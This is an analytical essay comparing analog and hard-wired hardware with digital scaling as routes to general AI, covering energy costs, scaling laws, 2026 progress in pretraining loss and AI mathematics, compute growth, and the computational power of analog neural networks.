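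Bajic reports in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the chip generates 17,000 tokens a second for one user and uses a tenth of the power of conventional hardware. In an outside trial described in heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, it reached almost 16,000. The model gives somewhat worse answers than it does on ordinary processors, because Taalas compressed its parameters to 3 and 6 bits.

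HC1 also allows a comparison between glass and hard-wired digital chips, which Wright and colleagues left for future work. The HC1 card draws about 200 watts and produces 17,000 tokens a second, so it uses 12 millijoules per token, or 1.5 picojoules per parameter. The digital machine they compared with glass in their table uses slightly less, at 1 picojoule per parameter. If their figures for glass are anywhere near right, hard-wired digital chips would still use more energy than glass.

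Digital hardware might not become too costly first, since affordability depends on total cost. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, designed a set of digital chips for a 120-billion-parameter model. Building the parameters in directly would have required more than 200 sets of photomasks, the stencils that print a chip's patterns, at a cost of about $6 billion. They put the parameters into the wiring instead. A four-bit parameter has only 16 possible values, so each artificial neuron has 16 regions, one for each value, and every input wire runs to the region for its weight. The circuit adds the inputs in each region, then multiplies the sum by that region's value. With inputs 3, 1 and 2 and weights 2, 5 and 2, it adds 3 and 2, multiplies the sum by 2, and adds 1 × 5 to get 15, using two multiplications instead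 of three. A neuron in this model has 2,880 inputs but needs only 16 multiplications.

Because the chips differ only in some of their upper wiring, they can share 60 of the 70 mask layers. Liu and colleagues estimate an initial cost of $184 million and another $44 million whenever the parameters change. They calculate that the design would produce 1,047 times as many tokens per joule as Nvidia's H100, but only about nine times as many per dollar over three years with annual updates. Nobody has built these chips, but the calculation shows that a thousandfold saving in energy can become a much smaller saving in money when the cost of the hardware is included.

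Hard-wired chips also have limits. Each new model needs new silicon, although Taalas changes only two of the chip's layers. It finishes a design in about two months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). Taalas expects its next chip to hold 20 billion parameters. At that density, a model with 10¹² parameters would need 50 chips, and one with 10¹⁸ would need 50 million. Wright and colleagues also point out that a transformer stores data about every earlier token in a conversation. This data changes constantly, so a factory cannot build it into the chip, and the chip still has to move it.

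Even so, hard-wired digital hardware is much closer to the market than glass. The chipmaker AMD completed its purchase of Taalas in November 2026 for about $2.9 billion (박, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*). Up to $1.4 billion of the price depends on later conditions.

### What nobody yet knows how to do

Wright and colleagues list the problems that researchers would have to solve before a physical foundation model could work:

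- Factories have no established way to write a trillion or more parameters into a three-dimensional block at scale.
- Researchers don't know which physical processes can express the calculations a foundation model needs, or what network structure would suit them. The best structure may not be a transformer.
- There may be no cheap way to convert an existing model such as GPT-5 into a hardware design.
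- Computer simulations of the hardware have to be accurate enough to design it and cheap enough to run many times.
- The finished device will differ from the simulation, and two copies may differ from each other. Small adjustable digital networks before and after the glass might compensate.
- One defect, such as a spot that scatters light, could ruin a device with billions of parameters.
- Smaller spots hold more parameters per cubic centimetre but store each less precisely.
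- Engineers would have to connect the device to digital electronics without using too many energy-hungry converters, and to decide what to do with devices that break or become obsolete.

Training is the most serious problem on their list, because the glass only runs a finished model. Developers first have to find the right parameters, presumably with digital computers. Suppose they trained a model with 10¹⁸ parameters on 10 trillion tokens, roughly the amount used to train large models today. At one operation per parameter for each token and 1 picojoule per operation, the forward passes alone would use 10¹⁹ joules, or about 2,800 terawatt-hours. The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model, built on an oscillator architecture* cites a projection of just over 1,000 terawatt-hours a year for all the world's data centres by the end of 2026. Calculating how to change the parameters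 would use more energy on top of that, and simulating light in glass takes more operations than running an ordinary neural network.

The cost argument therefore counts against the glass as well. If digital hardware is too expensive to train a model of this size, nobody will have the parameters to write into the glass. Wright and colleagues accept that digital simulation becomes impractical somewhere between 10¹² and 10¹⁸ parameters. They suggest that existing glass models could help design larger ones, that a digital manager could coordinate thousands of separate devices, or that the hardware could adjust its own parameters. Until one of these methods works, their proposal offers a way to run today's models cheaply but no way to train much larger ones.

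### Three barriers to emulating a brain

In *The Dimensionality Gap*, Mishra (2026) estimates what conventional chips would need to reproduce the activity of a human brain's 86 billion neurons, each connected to about 7,000 others. Mishra describes barriers in communication, memory bandwidth and energy, and concludes that flat silicon chips are structurally unsuited to the task. Two of the three calculations contain significant errors.

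The communication barrier comes from geometry. If a three-dimensional network is cut in half, the number of connections that fit across the cut grows as the two-thirds power of the number of neurons. On a flat chip it grows only as the square root. The ratio between them, the sixth root of the number of neurons, measures how much more congested the flat chip is. Mishra puts the sixth root of 8.6 × 10¹⁰ at 660, but it is about 66. Multiplying that by 7,000 connections gives 460,000 extra data movements rather than 4.6 million. Mishra also derives this figure for one time step of the whole network but applies it to every neuron separately, which the derivation does not justify.

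Some congestion does occur, but it grows slowly with network size. A network a million times larger would have only ten times as much. Large computers also extend beyond a single flat chip, with cables and optical fibres connecting their racks in three dimensions.

The arithmetic for memory bandwidth is correct. If each of 86 billion neurons fires once a second and updates 7,000 connections with 8 bytes each, the machine has to move 4.8 petabytes a second. Mishra calculates that this is about 1,400 times the bandwidth of a single H100, which moves 3.35 terabytes a second. But an emulation would use many chips, and about 1,430 H100s together have the necessary bandwidth. Mishra estimates that scattered memory access reaches only 1 to 10 percent of a chip's peak speed, which raises the number to between 14,000 and 143,000. That is about the scale of the largest training clusters, which Perkowitz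 put at up to 100,000 processors.

Some digital machines already have far more bandwidth than an H100. Peddie reports in *Is a paradigm change needed to realize AGI?* that a rack of 256 Groq chips reaches 40 petabytes a second, eight times Mishra's requirement. But each chip holds only 500 megabytes, so a rack stores 128 gigabytes. Mishra puts the brain's synaptic weights at 400 terabytes, which would fill more than 3,000 such racks. The difficulty is getting enough memory and bandwidth in the same machine.

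Mishra estimates that an H100 uses about 60 picojoules per operation, 300 times the brain's 0.2, by dividing the chip's 700 watts by 10¹³ operations a second. But an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so the true figure is nearer 0.7 picojoules. At that rate, the arithmetic for the brain's estimated 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second would take about 70 watts, rather than the 6 kilowatts Mishra's figure implies. The whole brain uses 20 watts.

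Mishra uses an estimate of 640 picojoules to fetch 8 bytes from a separate memory chip. At 10¹⁴ fetches a second, that comes to 64 kilowatts, about 900 times as much as the arithmetic. So the corrected calculation supports the central claim, that most of the cost comes from moving data, better than the original did. A cluster of 14,000 to 143,000 H100s would draw 10 to 100 megawatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is $1,000 to $10,000 of electricity an hour, which a government could pay for an experiment but nobody would pay for an ordinary worker.

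Mishra's alternative is a machine with at least ten stacked layers of electronic neurons, joined by optical connections. The first version would have a billion neurons and use at most 5 picojoules per synaptic operation. That limit is more than the H100 needs for arithmetic alone, but much less than it needs when memory access is included. The design is a set of targets, and Mishra calls it speculative.

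Mishra says that the analysis covers only brain emulation, not other routes to general AI such as scaling transformers, and that emulating a brain might not be sufficient for general AI. Most AI developers aren't trying to copy a brain neuron by neuron, so even a perfect version of the argument couldn't be used to estimate their costs.

### Rao's case for a new substrate

Investors have put a great deal of money behind Naveen Rao's broader version of the cost argument. Rao founded the AI chip company Nervana, which Intel bought, and now runs Unconventional AI. *The 80-Year Bet* (Rao and Bornstein, 2025) argues that digital computing may be the wrong substrate for AI, and contrasts the brain's 20 watts with data centres that use 4 percent of US electricity. Rao expects power to become the fundamental limit on AI within a few years. He wants to build silicon whose natural behaviour does the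 computing, because animals learn through the physics of their own tissue instead of calculating with numbers.

The Next Web reports that the company raised $475 million in its first funding round, at a valuation of $4.5 billion. In a presentation in *The next substrate for intelligence*, his colleague Krishnamoorthy gives the goal as a thousandfold gain in efficiency in five years, or roughly a fourfold gain each year. The company had not yet built a chip when it released its first model, Un-0, and ran the model in simulation.

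Krishnamoorthy also explains why better hardware might go unnoticed. Researchers design networks around matrix multiplication because current chips do it well, and chipmakers optimise for it because researchers use it. An analog machine could therefore look inefficient on today's networks but be efficient on networks designed for it. This is a good reason to fund experiments, though it doesn't help predict which will succeed.

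The brain runs on 20 watts, so physics allows general intelligence at very low power, but continuous quantities may not be the reason. The brain also keeps memory beside computation, wires itself in three dimensions and leaves most of its neurons silent at any moment. Digital engineers can copy all of these features to some extent, and Liu and colleagues project about the same thousandfold gain from a fully digital design. Rao might still be right that analog hardware will be the cheapest way to run AI, but to show this he needs a working chip and a comparison with the best specialised digital hardware as well as with general-purpose processors.

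### Whether synapse counts set a target

The case for models with 10¹⁵ parameters or more depends heavily on a comparison with the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses. If general AI needs about one parameter per synapse, today's largest models are at least ten times too small. If each synapse or neuron is equivalent to many parameters, they may be too small by a factor of thousands or millions.

But the result depends on what one counts. Wright and colleagues suggest that the synapses may be only the adjustable part of a machine that evolution has also optimised. Counting the proteins in the brain's cells gives 10²⁴. Because the method can give any answer from 10¹⁴ to 10²⁴, we can learn very little from it about what general AI requires.

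HC1 also uses its parameters far more often than the brain uses its synapses. Mishra estimates that an average neuron fires about once a second, so each of its synapses is used about that often. HC1 uses each of its 8 billion parameters 17,000 times a second. That makes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ multiplications a second, slightly more than Mishra's figure for the whole brain. Llama 3.1 8B, the model HC1 runs, is not a general AI, so matching the brain's rate of operations is not enough. But a machine that reuses each parameter thousands of times a second may not need as many parameters as the brain has synapses.

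The brain may have so many synapses partly because it has to learn from little experience. An 80-year life lasts about 2.5 billion seconds, so the brain has about 40,000 synapses for every second. A model with 10¹² parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens has ten tokens for every parameter. If general AI has to learn new tasks as quickly as people do, it might need a much larger network, which would strengthen the argument that digital hardware will become too costly. It might instead need a better learning method, which could run on the same digital chips.

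## The view that digital scaling will get there first

Some researchers expect digital machines to reach general AI before anyone can build, mass-produce and train a serious alternative. They could be right even if analog hardware would be cheaper. Their prediction requires models to keep improving for some years on chips that factories already make, and new kinds of hardware to keep arriving as slowly as they have in the past.

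### What a scaling law predicts

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining, and then test it on text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like" and checks the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The model's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct token, averaged over all the tokens in the test. If the model gave one correct token a probability of 50 percent and another 25 percent, its losses on them would be 0.69 and 1.39, averaging 1.04. Researchers also call this average log-perplexity, and a lower value means better predictions.

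A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the training run. In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in computation, data and parameters, a result the podcast CoRecursive uses to explain why adding more processors worked. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a later version to several hundred training runs:

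L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the model grew, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The last two terms come to 0.084 and 0.163, so the predicted loss is 1.94. Using ten times as many parameters and tokens takes about a hundred times the computation, since every token passes through every parameter, and lowers the loss to 1.81. Another hundredfold increase in computation would lower it only to 1.75. The formula predicts that the loss will keep falling by smaller amounts, but it doesn't predict what a model with a loss of 1.75 will be able to do.

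### Scaling beyond size

Until 2024, scaling mostly meant larger pretraining runs. Developers now also put a lot of computation into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a grader scores the answers, and training makes the choices behind high-scoring answers more likely. Models can also reason for longer by writing out intermediate steps, which lets them use more computation on harder questions. Better algorithms get the same result from less computation.

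Pretraining loss misses much of this progress, which shows up more clearly in the capabilities index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in pretraining loss. They score 126 and 153 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but score 127 and 149, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

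About half of recent progress may have come from outside pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, scores on the index rose 52 percent as fast as among the best open models overall, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the leading companies' own models.

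Algorithms and size are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token. In his invented numbers, the design might save about 10 percent in a small training run but make a very large run four times as efficient. A company with little computing power might never notice that the idea was good.

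All of these methods run on existing digital chips. A better training method can reach users in months, without a new factory.

### The record of 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published figures that AI companies normally keep secret. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from training a predictor on a very large body of data, so tracking progress in prediction is key to understanding progress in AI. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The probability assigned to the typical correct token therefore rose from 37 percent to 40 and then 47. The loss was measured on OpenAI's own computer code, so the figures are not comparable with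 Chinchilla's.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but about five months at the new one.

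A scaling law would not predict such a sharp acceleration, because if computation grows by the same factor every year, the formula gives smaller improvements each year. The acceleration therefore suggests better algorithms or training data, unless it comes from the measurement itself. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but mentions that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Raschka suggests that some gains may come from working out how much code to include in the training data, which would help on a test made of code. The steeper line also covers less than a year. But Anthropic's loss has fallen too, according to the curve Kaplan published in reply in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

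Other measures also show faster progress. METR estimates the length of the tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long those tasks take humans. It first estimated that this length doubled every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for more recent models at about three and a half months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year.

The mathematical results are harder to dismiss as an artefact. Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year, and that solutions began to appear one after another once the loss reached about 0.76. In the same month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The formal proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language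 that lets a computer check every step.

This was one of many such results. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the forum writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months. Mathematicians had resolved fewer between 1992 and 2025, and never more than four in a year. AI is also good at more than finding counterexamples, which might need more searching than insight. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

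These proofs are hard to reconcile with the view that digital machines can only rearrange what people have already worked out. They also pose a problem for McFadden's argument that logic gates cannot bind many ideas into a whole. A long proof in which every part depends on others seems to require such binding, at least in any sense that affects what a machine can do.

### What falling loss leaves open

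None of this shows that the models are general. Loss is an average, so a model can lower it by getting slightly better at millions of ordinary tokens while still failing at a rare but important kind of task. Loss can also understate a model's ability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine an extremely capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would give every Z a probability of zero, so its loss would be infinite.

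Nobody knows what loss a general AI would have, or how low the loss can go. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The 0.68 to 0.70 range is therefore a guess that some unspecified new ability will appear there.

Progress has also been uneven. Epoch AI analyzed whether progress in AI capabilities has sped up and found no acceleration on one of its four measures, which was based on a benchmark called WeirdML V2. Models taking this benchmark get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If so, some of the acceleration on the other measures comes from training on the kinds of task they test, but a general AI also has to handle kinds of task it was not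 trained on.

Mathematics suits this sort of training particularly well because a computer can check a proof and give the model a reliable grade. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, draws a broader conclusion from the Riemann proof. According to Huxiu, he argues that the hardest intellectual problems in almost every other field are easier than the Riemann hypothesis, so the remaining gaps are field-specific know-how, practical connections to the work, and experiments. He may be right about the difficulty of the problems, but picking up know-how in an unfamiliar field is part of what general AI means, so models that can't do this still lack generality. That gap may not come from the transformer's design, and even if it does, a different design could run on the same chips.

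### How much more computation is coming

The supply of computation is still growing fast, though more slowly than it was. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is estimated to have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The total computing power of all the AI chips in the world has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*).

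The slowdown matters for pretraining because the hundredfold increase in the Chinchilla example takes five years at 2.5-fold annual growth, but would take about two and a half at sixfold growth.

Running models depends on memory and connections as well as arithmetic. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. So ordinary engineering is already easing the memory wall somewhat on digital hardware.

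The largest training run on record still fits easily into one data centre. Our World in Data's highest estimate is for GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations. An H100 running at full speed uses 0.7 picojoules per operation, so the run would take about 180 gigawatt-hours. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Colossus 2 as the biggest, at 946 megawatts, which could supply this energy in eight days. Real training runs reach perhaps a third of full speed, so the run would take more like 24 days. A run ten times as large would take about eight months in the same building, or less on newer chips. The model with 10¹⁸ parameters that Wright and colleagues imagine is much further away, because the five million chips needed just to hold it would draw about as much power as five such data centres.

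Training computation can't keep growing at its recent pace for long. The amount used to train notable models has risen about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. If that continued while the supply of chips grew only 2.5-fold a year, the largest training run's share of the world's capacity would increase tenfold in just over four years. Spending can't keep growing at its recent pace for long either. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. Three more years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic's spending from about $40 billion a year to about $2.5 trillion. The view that digital scaling will reach general AI first therefore depends on that happening within a few years, or on better algorithms replacing increased spending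 as the source of progress.

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. But according to Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Such a shortage would give customers a strong reason to buy efficient analog hardware, if it existed. It would not stop a company with a large digital data centre from training the first general AI there.

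### How far conventional chips can improve

Conventional chips probably have room for another large gain in efficiency. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated the maximum efficiency of CMOS, the transistor technology in almost all digital chips. They added up the least energy a chip could lose in switching its transistors, in charging and discharging its wires, and in leakage. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of processors at the time.

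Even if chips improved 1.5-fold each year, faster than Wright and colleagues expect, they would need 13 years to use up a 200-fold gain. If the gain applied to the whole machine, it would cut the electricity cost of a thousand-token answer by their 10¹⁸-parameter model from $28 to 14 cents, but memory access would have to improve separately.

Someone who thinks general AI is three years away has little reason to worry about a limit that may be 13 years away, though analog hardware could still overtake digital hardware in the long run.

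### Forecasts of general AI and the pace of new hardware

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, expects general AI within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026). He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he has proposed is to train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity. His co-founder Shane Legg puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg means an agent that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, which is a somewhat lower standard than Hassabis's.

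Both men help run a company that builds digital AI, and nobody can check a forecast of something that has never happened. They do see unreleased models up close.

New chip technologies have taken much longer than three years to reach volume production. Researchers at Hitachi described a transistor with a raised, fin-shaped channel in 1989, and Intel began making such transistors in volume in 2011. Extreme ultraviolet light now prints the finest patterns on chips. Hiroo Kinoshita showed the first images made with it in the mid-1980s, and manufacturers first used it in volume production around 2019. Both inventions improved digital chips, which already had a huge market, so they had an easier path than a new way of computing would. Even an ordinary new generation of digital hardware takes time to install, and the forum writer Nesov expects most installations of an Nvidia system announced for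 2027 to be complete only in 2029.

These examples are less discouraging for some analog designs than for others. Factories already make analog circuits out of ordinary transistors, so a company that uses only standard silicon can skip the slowest part. Unconventional AI's target of a thousandfold efficiency gain in five years is at least consistent with the history of manufacturing. A block of glass with a trillion parameters needs a manufacturing process that doesn't exist, and developing one in a decade would be fast. But even five years is longer than Hassabis allows, and it doesn't include the time to learn how to train a large model on the new machine.

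Forecasters usually estimate when general AI will arrive, not what hardware it will run on, so published odds for a non-digital machine are hard to find. Legg's estimate of a 65 percent chance of success by 2028 does imply a ceiling. If no analog machine can run a sufficiently large model before then, analog hardware has at most a 35 percent chance of coming first. The true figure would be well below that, because the 35 percent also includes the chance that digital machines succeed later, in 2029 or 2035 for example, and the chance that nobody succeeds at all. For someone who gives digital AI only a 10 percent chance before 2028, the ceiling is 90 percent, which barely narrows the odds. The odds for analog hardware therefore depend mostly on how soon one expects digital AI to succeed.

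### If AI speeds up hardware research

Past delays may be a poor guide to future progress if AI takes over much of the research. Huxiu reports that in March 2026, agents at OpenAI independently completed 23 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and that in October they completed 46 percent. Huxiu also reports METR's estimate that the capabilities of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

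It is uncertain how much of that speed-up comes from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on inside access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes METR's view as a guess that AI is mostly responsible. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation, that Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI. On this account, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed once, in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If coding agents had caused the second jump on top of the first, the best models overall should now be improving about four times as fast as they originally did, and they aren't.

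Hardware research would in any case be harder to speed up than software research. AI can propose circuits, simulate materials and write the control software, and because a company can copy digital weights exactly, it can put thousands of identical AI researchers to work on these jobs. But someone has to make the device, test it, find out why samples fail, and build a factory. Suppose a technology normally needs 14 years of research and design and 6 years of factory construction and production trials. An AI that made the first part ten times faster and left the second unchanged would cut the total from 20 years to 7.4. Davidson thinks a shortage of computation could plausibly limit AI research to several times today's pace. Waiting for test chips is likely to limit hardware research more tightly than waiting for computer time limits AI research.

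An AI that could run most of this research on its own would already be close to general. In that case, digital AI would come first and then build the analog hardware, perhaps to spend less on electricity. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing pretrained models could become superhuman AI researchers with further training alone. If they are right, this order is more likely.

Analog hardware could still reach general AI first, even if a digital AI designed it. The digital AI might be very good at mathematics, programming and circuit design but unable to learn an unfamiliar job the way a person does. If the analog machine it designed supplied that missing ability, that machine would be the first general AI. But the AI would normally simulate a device before anyone built it, and if a small simulated version learned unfamiliar jobs well, the ability would already exist on digital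 hardware. Analog hardware would then get there first only if the full-sized version were too expensive to simulate.

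## Whether a continuous machine can compute what a digital one cannot

Mathematicians have largely answered the question of whether a digital computer could always simulate an analog machine, given enough time and memory. They usually compare analog machines with a Turing machine, an idealised digital computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a finite table of rules and an endless tape of symbols. At each step it reads one symbol and looks up in the table what to write there, which way to move along the tape and which rules to use next. It can run any program that an ordinary computer can, and it never runs out of memory.

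Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. An analog machine that solved this halting problem would do something no digital computer could, however large.

### A tape stored in a number

Recurrent networks, whose units feed their outputs back into the network, can keep computing for as long as a problem requires. In *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) studied networks in which each unit outputs a weighted sum, with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1. They proved that such a network with rational weights (ordinary fractions) can compute anything a Turing machine can. About 1,000 units are enough to run any program.

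A fixed number of units can replace an endless tape because the digits of a unit's output can store the tape's contents. Siegelmann and Sontag use base 4 and write each 0 on the tape as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3. The symbols 1, 0, 1 become 0.313 in base 4, which is 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64, or 0.859375. To read the first symbol, the network multiplies this number by 4 and subtracts 2. This gives 1.4375, which the unit cuts to 1. To remove that symbol, the network multiplies the original number by 4 and subtracts 3, which leaves 0.4375, or 0.13 in base 4. Reading again gives −0.25, which the unit raises to 0, the second symbol.

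The network never uses the digits 0 and 2, which leaves gaps between the values it has to tell apart. But each stored symbol takes two more bits of precision, so a tape of a thousand symbols needs a unit whose output is exact to 2,000 bits.

### Answers hidden in a weight

*Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1994) allows a network's weights to be any real numbers, including ones with endless digits that no program can calculate. With enough time, such a network can answer any yes-or-no question about strings of symbols, including the halting problem, which no Turing machine can solve. Only one of the weights needs to be a number that no program can calculate.

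The extra power comes from the digits of a weight, as a small example shows. Number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and choose a weight whose nth digit in base 4 is 3 if program n eventually stops and 1 if it doesn't. If programs 1, 3 and 4 stop and program 2 runs for ever, the weight begins 0.3133. To find out whether program 3 stops, the network removes the first two digits and reads the next one. It is always right, but only because the weight contained the answers from the start. An engineer would have to solve the halting problem before setting the weight. Siegelmann and Sontag's proof works in much the same way, except that the digits, in base 9, describe a logic circuit for each possible length of input.

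A digital computer with the same list of answers on its disk would do equally well for as many programs as the disk could hold answers for. The analog weight could hold far fewer. At a precision of one part in ten thousand, which von Neumann thought an analog machine could reach with some difficulty, the weight could hold about six answers. Holding a thousand would require a precision of one part in 10⁶⁰².

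Siegelmann and Sontag defend real weights by arguing that a resistance or a friction coefficient may be uncomputable and still affect how a system behaves. Even if so, there is no reason to expect the digits of a resistance to contain the answers to a hard problem. A long record of coin tosses is also very unlikely to match the output of any program, but it does not help solve the halting problem.

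They also proved that the number of bits that matter in each weight grows only in proportion to the number of steps in the run. For a run of any fixed length, a digital network with suitably rounded weights therefore gives exactly the same answers. They concede that their work may be irrelevant to human thought, because neurons are often taken to be imprecise. But they also suggest that limited precision may affect only what an observer can measure, not what happens inside the system.

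Changing the weights during the computation doesn't avoid the problem. Cabessa and Siegelmann claimed in 2011 that networks with evolving weights can compute more than Turing machines even if every weight is rational. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) replies that the new weights are an input, which the network neither computes itself nor gets from interacting with an environment. They add power only if their sequence is already uncomputable. Other researchers have ranked real-weight networks by the Kolmogorov complexity of their weights, according to *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023). Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints a given series of digits, so the ranking measures how much information someone has put into the weights.

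### The effect of noise

Real analog circuits are noisy, and noise removes the extra power. In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen model a network in which random noise shifts the state at every step. The network only has to be right with some fixed probability above one half. They prove that it can do no more than a finite automaton, however small the noise and whatever real numbers the weights are. The proof assumes that the network's values stay within fixed limits and that the noise spreads them out smoothly.

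A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape. It can check whether a string has an even number of 1s, since that takes only two states, one for even and one for odd. But it cannot check whether strings of arbitrary length have as many 0s as 1s, because the count can exceed its number of states. Noise limits an analog network in the same way, because it blurs neighbouring values together and leaves only a limited number that the network can reliably tell apart.

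Gaussian noise, which is common in electronics, is worse because it occasionally produces a large jump. Maass and Sontag proved in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* that a recurrent network with such noise cannot even recognise whether a string of arbitrary length began with a 0. Each step erases at least a small fraction of the difference that the first symbol made. To be right 90 percent of the time, the network must answer yes with probability at least 0.9 for strings that begin with 0 and at most 0.1 for the others, a difference of 0.8. If each step erases 1 percent of the difference, less than 0.8 can remain after 23 further symbols, so the network fails. Apart from a finite list of exceptions, its answer can depend only on the last few symbols it read.

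| Recurrent network | Computing power |
|---|---|
| Whole-number weights, no noise | Finite automaton |
| Rational weights, no noise | Turing machine |
| Arbitrary real weights, no noise | More than a Turing machine |
| Any weights, fixed amount of noise | At most a finite automaton |

The entry for whole-number weights comes from *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018).

Analog machines can still be useful despite these limits, which strictly apply to digital chips too, since those have noisy voltages and finite memory. But a digital chip restores its signals at every gate, so each step erases far less. If each step erased a fraction of 10⁻²⁰ instead of 1 percent, the same calculation would allow about 2 × 10¹⁹ steps. Maass and Sontag similarly reduce the effect of noise in analog networks without feedback by multiplying all the weights by a large factor. This pushes each unit's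 output close to one of its two extremes, where noise hardly changes it, so the unit behaves almost like a logic gate.

Ulmann and colleagues put the limit for robust analog machines higher, at exactly the power of a Turing machine. The two results are compatible because Maass and Orponen keep the amount of noise fixed as the problem grows, while the higher limit assumes that engineers can always reduce the noise to the level a computation needs. Neither result gives analog machines an advantage in what they can compute.

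The networks in these proofs have a fixed number of units. A field has a value at every point in space and so has infinitely many variables, but the limits still largely apply if it is noisy. *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems* (Braverman, Schneider and Rojas, 2019) proves that a digital computer can calculate the long-run statistics of a noisy system, even one with infinitely many variables, provided the system's possible states form a compact set. Roughly, this means that a finite number of small regions can cover all the states.

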